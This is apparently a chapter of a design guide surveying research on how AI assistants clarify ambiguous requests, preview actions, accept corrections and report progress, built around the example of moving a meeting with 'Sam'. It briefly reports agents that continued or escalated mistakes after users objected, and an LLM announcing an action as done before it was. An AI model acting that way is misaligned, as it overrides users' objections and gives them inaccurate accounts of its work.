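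Liu and colleagues tested how well agents decide whether to act, using 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task but refuse or ask for clarification on the other, which differs by a single change such as a missing detail or a conflicting record. An agent gets credit only if it handles both tasks correctly, so always acting or always refusing scores zero, and choosing at random can't score above 25 percent. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5 percent, and 13 models scored below 50 percent. How well a model did ordinary tasks was largely unrelated to how well it judged when to stop, so a builder can't assume that a more capable model will ask at the right time.

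The other inputs are easier to estimate than *e*. A builder can't know in advance how often the model will pick the wrong Sam, but does know that a sent email is permanent and that the department list has sixty people on it. A fixed rule, such as always asking before emailing more than ten people, doesn't require an estimate of *e*.

### Looking for the answer before asking

An assistant can resolve some ambiguities by checking the data it already has. *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) tests this with a simulated in-car assistant that has 58 tools and must follow 19 policies, one of which requires the driver's confirmation before it sends an email. An LLM plays the driver.

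The benchmark has 240 tasks, and 50 of them contain a deliberate ambiguity. In some, several routes lead to Paris and only the driver can say which one they want. In others, the driver has a stored preference for always taking the fastest route, and the assistant has to look it up. The assistant fails if it acts too early and ends up with the wrong result, or asks the driver something it could have found in the stored data. It also fails if it makes a wrong change, even if it later corrects it, because an unexpected change in a moving car can distract the driver.

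Kirmayr and colleagues scored each model on three runs of every task. The table gives the results on the 50 ambiguous tasks for six of the models they tested. All except GPT-4.1 used a reasoning mode.

| Model | Average success on one attempt | Succeeded at least once in three | Succeeded all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 68% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 70% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 56% | 66% | 38% |
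| GPT-5 | 46% | 68% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38% | 52% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 46% | 22% |

GPT-5 solved 68 percent of these tasks at least once but only 36 percent every time. A user could make the same request twice and get a sensible question the first time and a wrong guess the second. Kirmayr and colleagues examined GPT-5's failures by hand and found that about 90 percent of those on the ambiguous tasks came from acting before it had gathered the necessary information.

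Each of the 50 tasks counts for two percentage points, so Claude Opus 4.6's four-point lead over GPT-5.2 amounts to two tasks. Kirmayr and colleagues also inspected the failures in five GPT-5 runs of each ambiguous task and found that the simulated driver had made mistakes in 7 of the 250 runs. Newer models have since replaced all six and may do better.

GPT-5 followed some policies in one run and broke them in the next. A rule such as "confirm before sending an email" is therefore safer in the code that controls the mail tool than in the model's instructions. Kirmayr and colleagues note that production systems would typically have a rule-based layer to check safety-critical actions.

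For the request about Sam, the assistant should first check the obvious sources. If the user and Sam Ortiz exchanged messages this morning about finding a new time, asking "Which Sam?" is unnecessary and would probably annoy the user.

### Choosing the question

When the data doesn't show which interpretation the user meant, the assistant has to decide what to ask. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) trains a model to decide when to ask and how to word the question. In its example, a user asks for an "operating loss carryforward amount" and the table contains figures for 2018 and 2019. An ordinary model combines the two figures, while the trained model asks which year the user means.

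In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), an agent asks a question only if it expects the answer to clarify the user's goal and improve its next tool calls. The paper's example is a question asked after a tool call fails. An office assistant couldn't wait for a failed call before asking, because moving the wrong Sam's meeting wouldn't cause an error.

Information gain measures how much an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty. It is the entropy of the possible interpretations before the question minus their expected entropy after the answer. Eight equally likely readings of a request have an entropy of 3 bits, and a question that splits them in half removes 1 bit. Suppose the user could mean one of two possible Sams, and the calendar suggests a 90 percent chance that it's Sam Ortiz. Asking "Which Sam?" would remove only 0.47 bits, while asking which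 of two equally likely mailing lists the user means would remove 1 bit. The assistant should therefore ask about the list first.

Information gain doesn't account for the harm a mistake would cause. A question about the wording of the meeting's title would score as high as one about who receives the email if the system were equally unsure about both. A builder should multiply the information gain by that harm, or at least leave out questions whose answers barely matter.

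Chan, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2026), in *PleaSQLarify*, used information gain to help people query a database in ordinary language. Their system works in four steps:

1. It samples 50 possible queries from GPT-4o and discards any that are invalid.
2. It runs the rest and groups those that return similar results, so that the user never has to choose between two queries that do the same thing.
3. It finds the parts of a query that distinguish one group from another, and asks a yes-or-no question about the part with the highest expected information gain.
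4. It removes the queries that don't fit the answer, regroups the rest and asks again.

In a simulation, this process often took three to five questions to rule out all but queries with equivalent results, while the simpler methods needed more. That many questions may be reasonable for a complicated database query, but few people would answer five to move a meeting.

Twelve computer science students and professionals then used the system on five ambiguous requests about a film database. They completed 84.4 percent of the subtasks, counting partial solutions. Several hadn't noticed that a request was ambiguous until they saw the alternatives. Participant P6, for example, realised that a request for films "lasting 2 hours" could mean exactly two hours or at least two hours. Five participants found a query they liked better than the one they originally wanted.

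Seven of the twelve participants, however, failed to find their original interpretation in at least one task, although they reached another result that satisfied them. Some felt limited by the initial set of queries, which is to be expected when a system can ask only about interpretations its model has sampled. P3 complained of "validating more, rather than being in control". The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the questions worked better than letting people rewrite their requests.

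### Offering several interpretations at once

An assistant can respond to every plausible interpretation of a request in one message, so it doesn't have to wait for the user to clarify. Saparina and Lapata trained a model to do this. Given the request "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", it should produce one query in which the budget applies to both genres and another in which it applies only to thrillers, each with a sentence explaining the interpretation.

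The researchers trained Qwen3 4B by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a reward. The model could give at most five interpretations of a request, each with an answer. For ambiguous requests, the reward depended on how many of the valid answers the model found. For clear requests, it penalised unnecessary alternatives.

On 131 ambiguous database questions, the small trained model found every valid answer 74.1 percent of the time. A later version of the paper adds GPT-5.4, which did so 16.0 percent of the time at its highest reasoning setting, with the same instructions but no special training. The small model had an advantage because it was trained on questions from the same collection. On a collection it hadn't been trained on, it found every valid answer 49.1 percent of the time.

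Human judges found that about nine in ten explanations matched the corresponding answers. The main weakness was that the model treated clear questions as ambiguous. On a set of conversational questions, only 40.7 percent of its answers to clear questions matched the accepted answer, partly because it kept adding alternatives. Users who ask a simple question then have to read answers they don't need.

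The pairs also covered more of the valid answers than a process built on clarifying questions did (74.1 versus 63.4 percent on the database questions). The comparison somewhat favors the pairs, because the model wasn't trained to ask clarifying questions and another LLM played the user. Saparina and Lapata didn't test which format people prefer.

The method suits requests for information better than requests for action. An assistant can show two lists of films and let the user ignore one, but it can't move both meetings and email both lists. It can instead prepare two versions of the change and ask the user to choose between them before it carries out either. Saparina and Lapata suggest a similar approach, in which the user picks an interpretation from a list or types their own if none fits.

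### Showing the change before making it

A preview can show the user details of the planned action that a question leaves out. In *Just Like This*, El Alaoui, Bigham and Rekimoto (2026) built a system for creating moving objects in a 3D scene through speech and hand movements. A user might say "put a door on the gate, opening like this" and trace an arc in the air. The system then shows a translucent door that swings the way it understood the gesture. The user can approve, reject or correct the preview, and the system treats moving on to something else as approval.

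For the request about Sam, a preview could show the meeting as a pale block on Friday afternoon, next to the unsent email and its recipients. The user might then notice a clash with another appointment, which asking "Which Sam?" or "Which Friday?" would not have revealed. The system can reasonably treat silence as approval for a virtual door, which the user can change later, but not for an email.

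Twelve people used three versions of the system. They reported finishing 47 percent of the tasks with speech alone, 69 percent when they could also point, and 89 percent when they could also show sizes and movements with their hands. All three versions used the same previews and clarifying questions, so the improvement doesn't show whether the previews helped.

A cautious system can interrupt users often. The study's software turned a command into a question whenever the model's confidence was too low, and it asked a question in 40 to 42 percent of turns. El Alaoui and colleagues didn't measure how many of these questions resolved the request. If each question counts as a loss of 5, an assistant that asked this often would lose about 2 per turn on questions alone. Staying silent leads to the same loss in the earlier example with *H* = 20, so asking this often would be worthwhile only if the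 harm were greater.

Frequent questions may also lose their value. Someone who has approved twenty harmless previews in a row may approve the next one without reading it, in which case their approval doesn't show that they agree with it.

An assistant can reduce interruptions by asking only about the action that needs clarification. If it is fairly sure about Sam Ortiz and the date, and the calendar tool doesn't notify invitees automatically, it can move the meeting and hold the email. The user would see "I've moved your meeting with Sam Ortiz to Friday 11 December at 2 p.m. Who should get the email?" above the draft, with buttons for the project list (8 people) and the department list (60 people).

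## Helping users notice and correct a misreading

In that message, the system asks the user to choose the mailing list but presents Sam Ortiz and Friday 11 December as settled. If either is wrong, the user has to notice and correct the mistake.

Suppose the user meant Friday the 18th. They read "Friday 11 December", recognise "Friday" and close the window. An easier way to correct the date wouldn't have helped, because they didn't know it was wrong. Another user might notice the mistake while walking into a meeting. Correcting it means opening the calendar, finding the event and rewriting the email, so they put it off and forget. Even when the user says "No, the 18th", the assistant might add a second meeting instead of moving the first, or leave the old date in the email.

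In the formula for expected loss, *c* is the probability that a user corrects a wrong statement. It equals the probability that the user notices the mistake multiplied by the probability that they correct it once they notice. If users notice 95 percent of mistakes and correct 40 percent of those, *c* is 0.38, and perfect correction controls would raise it to 0.95. If they notice 40 percent and correct 95 percent of those, *c* is the same, but perfect controls would raise it only to 0.40. A builder therefore needs to know whether users are failing to notice mistakes or failing to correct the ones they notice.

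Explanations may help users notice errors more than they help users correct them. Participants in *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024) found explanations and examples more useful for identifying errors in a database query than for repairing them. Users can also notice a problem without knowing what to correct. In three trials with a cooking game in *When Should Users Check?* (2025), participants saw that an agent's result was unexpected but couldn't find its first error, which they had overlooked because they expected the agent to correct itself later.

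### The soccer-viewing study

In *Who's That Player?*, Lee, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of showing users how a system interpreted their spoken questions. They first collected 215 questions from five people watching soccer clips. Two researchers classified 149 of the questions as ambiguous in one of four ways, 25 as clear, and 41 as unanswerable from the match data because they asked about things like tactics or rules. The team then designed a visual cue for each kind of ambiguity.

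| Ambiguity | Questions | Example | What the system shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric: which statistic | 66 | "Player 11 in black uniform, is he good?" | A panel with the statistic and period it assumed |
| Referential: which person or thing | 56 | "What about the other one?" | Name and number badges over two or three players |
| Temporal: which moment | 21 | "Please replay the foul situation again" | A row of thumbnails with the chosen moment highlighted |
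| Spatial: which place | 6 | "Why did the opponent foul in that area?" | Labelled zones on the pitch |

GPT-4o classifies each new question, and its label determines which cue appears. Its labels matched the researchers' on 86.5 percent of the 215 questions. Its most common error, in 12 cases, was labeling a question outside the four categories as one about statistics. Lee and colleagues warn that the wrong cue can make a wrong interpretation seem plausible. The categories came from the same 215 questions, so accuracy could be lower on questions from new viewers.

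Sixteen people then watched reconstructed German league matches through a headset, as small 3D scenes on a tabletop. Each person used a version that answered only by voice and a version that added the visual cues. In some scenarios, the researchers made the system misread the question on purpose. For example, when a participant asked "Who passed it?" after a goal, the system would name someone who had passed the ball earlier in the attack. The researchers told participants that the system might misinterpret their questions and asked them to correct it with follow-up questions.

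With the cues, participants found it easier to tell which player the system was referring to (5.94 against 4.69 without them, on a seven-point scale), which moment it was showing (6.25 against 4.69) and what alternatives it had considered (4.75 against 3.62). Their rating for identifying what had gone wrong rose from 4.31 to 5.06, but the increase was not statistically significant. Satisfaction rose from 4.56 to 5.69. Trust didn't change significantly (5.00 against 4.44), and neither did perceived clutter.

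Participants used correction language in 5.6 percent of their questions with the cues and 3.3 percent without them. Each person asked about 30 questions per version, so the difference is less than one extra correction per person. When the system misread a question and showed its interpretation, participants made a correction in only 38 percent of scenarios, which is the value of *c* in the earlier examples. Lee and colleagues don't give the matching figure for voice alone, so it's unclear whether the cues raised the correction rate in these scenarios.

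The value of *c* affects the choice between acting silently and stating the interpretation. In the earlier example with *H* = 40, stating it has the lower expected loss only if *c* is above one third. Participants in the study expected errors and knew they were supposed to correct them, so office users might correct fewer. But they might correct more, because a wrong meeting matters more to them than a wrong answer about a soccer clip.

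### Why participants made so few corrections

Lee and colleagues conclude that the effort of correcting the system was "the binding constraint". Participants could correct it only by speaking, so someone who wanted a different moment had to describe it. Tapping a thumbnail would have been easier. The researchers recommend such controls, but they didn't test a version with them.

The results for each kind of ambiguity give this explanation only mixed support. The table shows the percentage of questions that contained correction language.

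| Ambiguity | Misread, voice only | Misread, with cues | Read as planned, voice only | Read as planned, with cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referential | 11.2 | 9.9 | 0.0 | 14.1 |
| Temporal | 1.2 | 7.5 | 0.0 | 3.8 |
| Metric | 0.0 | 7.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Spatial | 6.1 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 3.1 |

With the cues, viewers corrected more misread moments and statistics, but no more misread players. If effort were the main limit, the cues should have helped most with players, because a viewer can read the right name from a badge, while correcting a moment or statistic usually takes more careful wording. However, none of the changes in the misread scenarios was statistically significant, and with 16 participants the study could easily have missed a real effect.

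The study also didn't measure whether participants noticed each error. Their ratings show that they could tell which player the system meant, but they may not have known it was the wrong player, since half of them rarely watched soccer. The instruction that produced the errors also allowed a wrong statistic, which a display of the interpretation can't expose. A panel could correctly read "Shots · This Match" while the number of shots was wrong.

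Anchoring, the tendency to judge from the first value one sees, could also explain the low correction rate. Lee and colleagues cite Nourani and colleagues (2021) on how visible AI outputs can anchor users to an initial interpretation even when it contains errors. Someone who asks about "that player" without a clear idea of which one may accept the name on the highest badge. A user who said "Friday" while thinking vaguely about next week may read "Friday 11 December" and decide they meant that date. Making the date easier to change does little to help that user. For places on the pitch, viewers may have found the system's choice close enough.

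Lee and colleagues detected corrections by searching for phrases such as "not that", "instead" and "I mean". This search misses many rephrased questions. For example, participant P04 began "When did that, uh..." and got an answer about a pass, then asked "When did Bayern score their first goal?" The second question looks like a correction but contains none of the phrases the paper lists. The search could also count ordinary questions as corrections, because its patterns include words like "specific".

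The 14.1 percent for players in the last column is odd because it means participants who saw the cues corrected the system more often when it was supposed to be right. Lee and colleagues interpret this as active checking. In an exchange they quote with this result, a participant asks how often "he" scores, gets an answer about Jeremie Frimpong and replies, "Not that player, but the player from the blue team." That participant apparently had someone else in mind, so this may have been an ordinary misreading. The researchers had labelled each scenario in advance by what a viewer would probably mean, so a reading labelled correct could still be wrong for a particular participant.

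The voice-only version had no graphics, so the study can't separate the effect of showing an interpretation from the effect of adding visual information. It gives reasonable evidence that the cues made the system's assumptions easier to see, but it doesn't establish that the effort required stopped people from correcting them.

Other research suggests that noticing a misreading is often harder than correcting it. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 12 people's everyday AI use, found that users were often unaware of their lapses in oversight. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface for checking an agent's actions made participants more confident in their decisions but not meaningfully more accurate.

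### Comparing editable and read-only interpretations

Letting users edit the system's interpretation should make misreadings easier to correct. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) is the closest large test of this. In it, 248 people used a simulated assistant, built on GPT-3.5-turbo, for six tasks such as setting alarms and booking flights. Some participants could edit the assistant's plan, and others had to accept it. Within each group, some checked every action as the assistant carried out the plan.

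Three of the six plans had flaws. Among participants who could not edit the plans, only 3 to 21 percent said they distrusted a flawed plan, depending on the task and group. Editing clearly improved the result of only one task, in which the plan had wrongly combined two currency exchanges into one step. None of the participants who could not edit that plan completed both exchanges, compared with 10 to 13 percent of those who could.

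Editing also made good plans worse. The three correct plans started with a quality score of 5 out of 5 and averaged between 4.3 and 4.8 after editing. On the alarm task, 75 to 82 percent of participants with editable plans got the right result, compared with 89 to 95 percent with fixed plans. These plans were long outlines with formatting rules, so choosing between two people named Sam should be much less risky.

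Checking individual actions helped with the trip-planning task, where the plan was correct but the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Participants who could check and change its choice succeeded 22 to 23 percent of the time, compared with 3 to 6 percent for the others. A specific itinerary may be easier to judge than a general plan, although most participants still ended up with the wrong itinerary.

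Newer studies use better models but are smaller. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) gave 24 people a spreadsheet agent that asked questions and then showed an editable plan. Participants directly answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions, but only two edited the plan, though 14 praised the option. The finished spreadsheets were similar to those from a version without planning. The researchers planted no errors, so the study can't show how many mistakes people would catch with an editable plan. It suggests people are more willing to answer a question than to search a plan for something to change.

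In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) tested PISTA, an agent that pauses after each step so that the user can correct it. The 16 participants wrote prompts averaging 13 words with PISTA and 28 words with an ordinary agent. With PISTA, they found slightly more problems per session (2.12 against 1.75) and completed about as much of the task (53 against 50 percent). The ordinary agent also hid its steps, so the study compares visible, editable steps with hidden ones. One participant, P9, said they felt less need to check PISTA's work thoroughly because they trusted it more.

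*Editable XAI* (2026) comes closer to directly comparing editable and read-only displays. It assigned 43 students to read a model's decision rules for predicting things like house prices, to edit the rules, or to edit them with the AI's help. Students who edited the rules said they understood them because they had written them, while some in the read-only group struggled with rules that made no sense to them. But the paper cautions that users who misunderstand the subject can teach the model their own mistakes. That risk is lower when a user corrects the name "Sam", since nobody else knows better which Sam they meant.

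### Designing the correction

An assistant can help users notice a misreading by starting its reply with the detail it is least sure of. If the calendar contains two Sams, the reply could begin "Sam Ortiz, not Sam Reed: I've moved your meeting to Friday 11 December at 2 p.m." If the date is less certain, it could begin "Friday 11 December, not the 18th". The software can identify the doubtful detail by counting the matching people or dates, so it doesn't need the model's confidence score.

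Naming the alternative gives the user something to compare with the chosen value, which might reduce anchoring, but the evidence is mixed. Several of Chan and colleagues' participants noticed an ambiguity only when they saw the alternatives, but the soccer system's badges also showed alternatives and didn't lead users to correct misread players more often.

Users should also be able to tap any value in the reply to correct it. Tapping "Sam Ortiz" would show Sam Reed's meeting on Wednesday 16 December and a box for typing another name. Tapping "Friday 11 December" would show the 18th and a calendar. The software should write the selected meeting or date directly into the intermediate representation, so that no model has to interpret the correction.

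An experiment in *IDEA* (2026) supports changing values directly. Experts reviewed 100 wrong predictions and corrected 38 by editing the factors behind them. Giving an LLM equivalent feedback in words on the same cases corrected 12. The two methods also made their predictions differently, so editing may not explain the whole gap.

Users who are speaking need an equally short way to make a correction. In Van Dam's example, a user says "Transfer 50 euros to Robert" and then "No 40", which should change only the amount. His system treats what the user says next as part of the current transfer unless the user indicates that they want a new one. An office assistant likewise has to distinguish "No, Reed", which replaces the meeting, from "Reed's too", which adds one.

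As soon as the user objects, the software should pause any action still waiting to run, including the email, without relying on the model to do so. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) examined 42 incidents in which users failed to stop an agent. In 25 of them, the agent continued or escalated its mistake after the user objected. Because the incidents were all failures, they don't show how often agents ignore objections.

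After a correction, the assistant should rerun only the steps that depend on the corrected value. Freund, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Flowco*, built a data-analysis tool on this principle. The user draws the analysis as a graph of connected steps, and the software passes each change on to the steps that depend on it. This prevents a later step from using an outdated value. For the request about Sam, the dependencies look like this:

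| Correction | What the assistant works out again | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Friday the 11th to the 18th | Whether the time is free, the calendar change, the email text | Sam Ortiz, the mailing list |
| Sam Ortiz to Sam Reed | The meeting and its usual time, the meaning of "Friday", whether the time is free, the calendar change, the email text | The mailing list, if the user chose it |

Changing which Sam the user meant also affects the date. Sam Reed's meeting is on Wednesday the 16th, so someone who wants to move it to "Friday" more likely means the 18th than the 11th. If the assistant changed only the name, it would move the meeting five days earlier. But if the user had already picked the 11th, the assistant should keep it. The system in *Editable XAI* similarly lets users lock a value they have edited so that later training can't change it.

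Asking an LLM to rewrite the whole record would be riskier, because the LLM might change the mailing list while correcting the name. *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* reports that repairing one property of a specification can introduce faults elsewhere. It suggests setting rules for how properties may combine and regenerating only the property that needs repair.

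Users also need to see what a correction will affect. When Sabouri and colleagues tried an earlier version of PISTA with eight people, five hesitated to edit because they couldn't predict what else their edits would change. PISTA therefore keeps the original sequence of steps beside the corrected one, and 15 of its 16 users used this feature. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) found that richer editing tools reduced effort without improving the final plans. It recommends previewing an edit's effects, because users still have to check that the edited plan fits together. For charts, *RAGE-Vis* (2026) shows which fields an edit targets and which others it affects.

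Displaying the changed settings can also expose a new misreading. A participant in *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (2026) asked a mapping tool to group election results "by increments of 0.25". The map changed, but the tool's controls showed that the model had switched the grouping method to "Equal Interval". The participant realised that the edit was only partly right and guessed that the word "increment" had caused the switch.

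Suppose the user taps "Sam Ortiz" and chooses Sam Reed, whose meeting is at 10 a.m. The assistant restores Ortiz's meeting, checks that 10 a.m. on the 18th is free, moves Reed's meeting there and rewrites the unsent email. It then reports: "Your meeting with Sam Ortiz is back on Thursday 10 December at 2 p.m. Your meeting with Sam Reed has moved from Wednesday 16 to Friday 18 December at 10 a.m. I've updated the email draft." The user should also be able to tap the new date to change it, since the assistant inferred it. If the first email has already gone out, the assistant should tell the user who received it and draft a correction for the user to approve.

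## Writing status updates while the work runs

How easily a user can fix a system's misreading of their request depends on how far the work has got. If the system puts the wrong date in an email to eight colleagues, a user who notices before it goes out can cancel it with one tap, but noticing a minute later means writing to all eight. Status updates let the user know whether there is still time to cancel.

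### What an update should contain

An update should name the object the assistant is changing and the step under way. It should also separate what is already final from what isn't, and make clear whether the user can still stop the rest. For the request about Sam, suppose the calendar responds slowly and the mail tool holds each email for a minute before sending it. The messages could then run like this:

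| Time | Message | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | "I'll move your meeting with Sam Ortiz from Thursday to Friday 11 December at 2 p.m. and email the project list (8 people)." | Stop everything |
| 4 s | "Checking whether you and Sam Ortiz are free on Friday 11 December at 2 p.m. Nothing has changed yet." | Stop everything |
| 9 s | "Your meeting with Sam Ortiz is now on Friday 11 December at 2 p.m. Writing the email to the project list." | Move the meeting back, cancel the email |
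| 14 s | "The email is ready. It goes to the 8 people on the project list in 60 seconds unless you stop it." | Move the meeting back, edit or cancel the email |
| 74 s | "I moved your meeting with Sam Ortiz to Friday 11 December at 2 p.m. and emailed the 8 people on the project list." | Move the meeting back, send a correction |

The three messages between the direct reply and the completion report are the status updates.

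Now suppose the assistant shows only "Working on it" for 74 seconds, then gives the same completion report. A user who meant Friday the 18th doesn't see "11 December" until the email is in eight inboxes.

The wording should change when the state of the work changes. "Moving the meeting" is right until the calendar tool returns a success code, and "is now on Friday" is right only afterwards. (An LLM may write "is now on Friday" too early, a problem for the next section.)

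A single "Stop" button would be ambiguous at 30 seconds, because the meeting has already moved but the email hasn't been sent. A user who presses it may expect the meeting to go back to Thursday. Two buttons, "Don't send the email" and "Move the meeting back", avoid the confusion. If the calendar tool notifies invitees automatically, the 9-second message should also say that Sam Ortiz has received a notification, since moving the meeting back won't unsend it.

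### Updates compared with silence

*What Are You Doing?* (Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues, 2026) includes a 2025 comparison of products that handled updates very differently. The coding tool Cursor gave almost no updates until it finished, while the agent Manus narrated every step. The search assistant Perplexity showed its planned steps but not the intermediate results.

Kirmayr and colleagues then tested updates against silence with 45 people from a car company, who sat in a full-size mock-up of a car and spoke to a voice assistant. The experiment varied three things, each with two levels, which is why researchers call it a 2 × 2 × 2 design:

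- **Feedback:** updates during the work, or silence until the final answer.
- **Length:** a task with three steps that took 26 seconds, or one with six steps that took 45 seconds.
- **Attention:** sitting in the parked car, or also keeping a simulated car in its lane with mouse clicks.

Every participant did all eight combinations. In the longer task, they asked the assistant to take them to a Mr. Bergheim, whose address was in an email, and to add a fast-charging stop if the battery would drop below 10 percent. The silent version made a clicking sound, displayed "I am planning..." and then said nothing for 33 seconds before it began a long final answer. The other version spoke and displayed an update every five seconds. For example, it reported that it had found Lukas Bergheim in the contacts, then that it had found his address in an email, and then that it was checking the battery. It ended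 with a shorter summary, so both versions finished at the same time.

| Rating | Change with updates (95% confidence interval) | Effect size *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived speed (1 to 7) | +0.90 to +1.54 | 1.01 |
| User experience (weighted score) | +0.06 to +0.24 | 0.54 |
| Trust (1 to 7) | +0.01 to +0.60 | 0.38 |
| Task load (0 to 100, lower is better) | −8.54 to −0.35 | −0.26 |

The effect size *d* expresses a difference in standard deviations, and by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The effect on perceived speed is large and fairly certain, even though both versions took the same time. Perceived speed also fell less between the short and long tasks with updates (0.22 points) than without them (0.48 points).

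The effect on trust is much less certain, since the interval almost reaches zero. The fall in task load surprised the researchers, who had expected repeated messages to increase it. This fall came mainly from lower frustration, while mental demand and time pressure didn't change significantly. Steering at the same time made no consistent difference to the benefits. But all four measures are ratings, so they don't show whether listening to updates made anyone steer worse.

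The study doesn't show whether the additional trust was deserved. The researchers wrote the assistant's messages in advance, and the assistant completed every task in both versions. Its updates were also correct, except that in the published script the first update after a request to drive to "work" is about the route "home". Trust rose although the assistant was no more reliable with updates than without them. Participants also read their requests aloud from a screen, so they had no particular Mr. Bergheim in mind and no reason to check whether the assistant had found the right one. Although the tasks gave them almost no risks to detect, they rated the version with updates higher for helping them detect and handle risks (*d* = 0.60).

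The experiment also had no condition in which the assistant said "Working on it" every five seconds. Kirmayr and colleagues left it out because earlier research had repeatedly shown that such cues make waits feel shorter. They argue that updates need content, citing a study in which explaining a delay raised trust and merely announcing it did not. That is plausible, but their experiment can't show how much of the gain in perceived speed came from the content and how much from hearing anything at all. Some of the benefit may also have come from the shorter final answer. One participant (P1) said of the silent version, "It's the same information, but a complete dump is harder to absorb."

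### Reducing detail over time

In interviews after the tasks, most participants wanted the assistant to say less once it had proved reliable and learned their routines, but to give more detail again for anything new, ambiguous or risky. P5 was happy for it to pick the faster McDonald's without discussion, while P13 warned that "With emails, a lot can go wrong." When music was playing or passengers were present, some wanted one summary at the end to avoid interruptions, and others still wanted every update. Many asked for a way to mute the assistant.

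Kirmayr and colleagues conclude that an assistant should start with detailed updates and shorten them as it proves reliable. They base this on predictions from people who had spent about an hour with an assistant that made no mistakes, and nobody has yet tested the policy over weeks of use.

The policy also needs a measure of reliability, and a lack of corrections is a poor one. If an assistant misreads 10 requests in 100 and users correct 38 percent of the misreadings, as they did in the soccer-viewing study, it receives about four corrections and appears to be right 96 percent of the time. If it then shortens its updates, users will be even less likely to notice the other misreadings. A builder could instead count only the values that users have explicitly confirmed, for instance by choosing Sam Ortiz from a list. The builder should count them separately for each kind of action, because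 a long run of correct calendar changes is little evidence that the assistant picks the right mailing list.

A regular user may not need to see "Checking whether you are free", but the 14-second message must always show the recipients and the time left to cancel.

### Waits that are too long to watch

The in-car results apply to tasks of up to about a minute. Kirmayr and colleagues doubt that these results extend to agents that work for many minutes, where constant updates would probably overwhelm people. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) studied waits from around 15 seconds to several minutes, which it calls micro-waits.

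They first interviewed 12 employees of a large technology company who used agents every day. Ten often watched the agent work to catch mistakes. This occasionally helped, as when S1 saw an agent "looking at the wrong folder" and stopped it. But participants mostly couldn't understand the agent's trace, the running text of its reasoning and actions. S12 said, "I don't know what it's doing." (A later section discusses whether such a trace is a true account of the model's reasons.) Eleven of the 12 switched to other work during waits, and that work often held their attention for longer than they intended. They also couldn't plan around a wait, because the same agent might finish in seconds or take an hour.

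Pu and colleagues then built Sidecar, a second assistant in a panel beside the agent's chat. It reads the conversation, the trace and the unfinished work, and lists decisions the agent has made that the user's prompt didn't specify. For instance, it might point out the formula the agent chose for the number of dishes in an app that plans shared meals. It also suggests ideas to explore and answers questions. Sidecar can't change the work, so users can think aloud in it without causing an unwanted edit.

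Sixteen people each did two tasks, one with Sidecar and one without. Half made short videos and half built small web apps. The typical wait lasted a little over a minute in both conditions.

| Measure | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Waits in which the participant left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| Share of waiting time on other tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Attention felt fragmented (median, 1 to 7) | 6.0 | 3.0 |
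| Felt involved in what the AI was doing (median, 1 to 7) | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Mental demand (median, 1 to 7) | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The list of decisions showed participants what their instructions had left out. P2 said it found "places where I had to make decisions that I didn't think about." Six participants discovered an unwanted decision while the agent was still running, and V2 interrupted the agent because of one. P1 said that without Sidecar, they didn't understand what the agent was doing until they saw the finished interface.

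This took more mental work, and the rating for mental demand doubled. Participants welcomed the part of that work spent thinking about their own task, but they also had to work out what each suggestion meant and how it related to the agent's progress. Suggestions about several steps ahead were tiring. V1 was comfortable thinking one step ahead, but new suggestions kept arriving while they were following up the last one. P7, a designer, had no use for a decision about an algorithm and would rather have known where the agent got its spacing and fonts.

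The study tested all the features together, so it can't separate the effect of the list of decisions from that of the chat or the suggested ideas. Five participants mentioned novelty as a reason for their engagement, so that engagement might fade. Still, the comments about missing instructions are specific enough to be convincing, and they match the purpose of stating an interpretation.

An office assistant can provide the most useful part of Sidecar more simply. Sidecar needs a model to infer the agent's decisions from a long trace, which the model may misread. For the request about Sam, ordinary code can turn the record's `filled_in` field into an update such as "You didn't say which team, so I'm using the project list (8 people)."

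### Choosing the channel

Even a well-written update fails if the user is looking elsewhere. *Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested several channels for updates with 30 people who solved arithmetic problems while an agent copied scores into a spreadsheet behind the browser window. The researchers made the agent enter two wrong scores in each column of 16. A correct score earned 3 points and a wrong one lost 12, so it was worth checking the agent's work.

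One version reported only in a chat window. A second added a small window that stayed on top and described the agent's progress in text. The third, the full Sidekick system, also put a screenshot in that window and gave it a background colour that shifted from green to red as problems accumulated. When the user returned to the spreadsheet, Sidekick paused the agent and replayed its recent actions with a spoken summary.

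| Version | Errors left in the spreadsheet | Spreadsheet score |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 2.51 | 78.9 |
| Chat and a text window | 2.32 | 68.9 |
| Sidekick | 1.31 | 98.4 |

About half as many errors remained with Sidekick as with chat alone. Arithmetic scores, how often people switched tasks and how long they spent monitoring the agent did not change significantly. The text window did no better than chat. Participants found it hard to read while calculating, and its colour never changed, which P9 said "made it seem everything was fine". A status display that looks the same whether the work is going well or badly can therefore do harm by falsely reassuring users.

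Sidekick improved the total score over chat alone, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance, perhaps because some people found Sidekick distracting. One participant, P10, wanted only a simple colour cue. Trust ratings were similar in all three versions. That contrasts with the in-car study, possibly because participants here could see the agent making mistakes.

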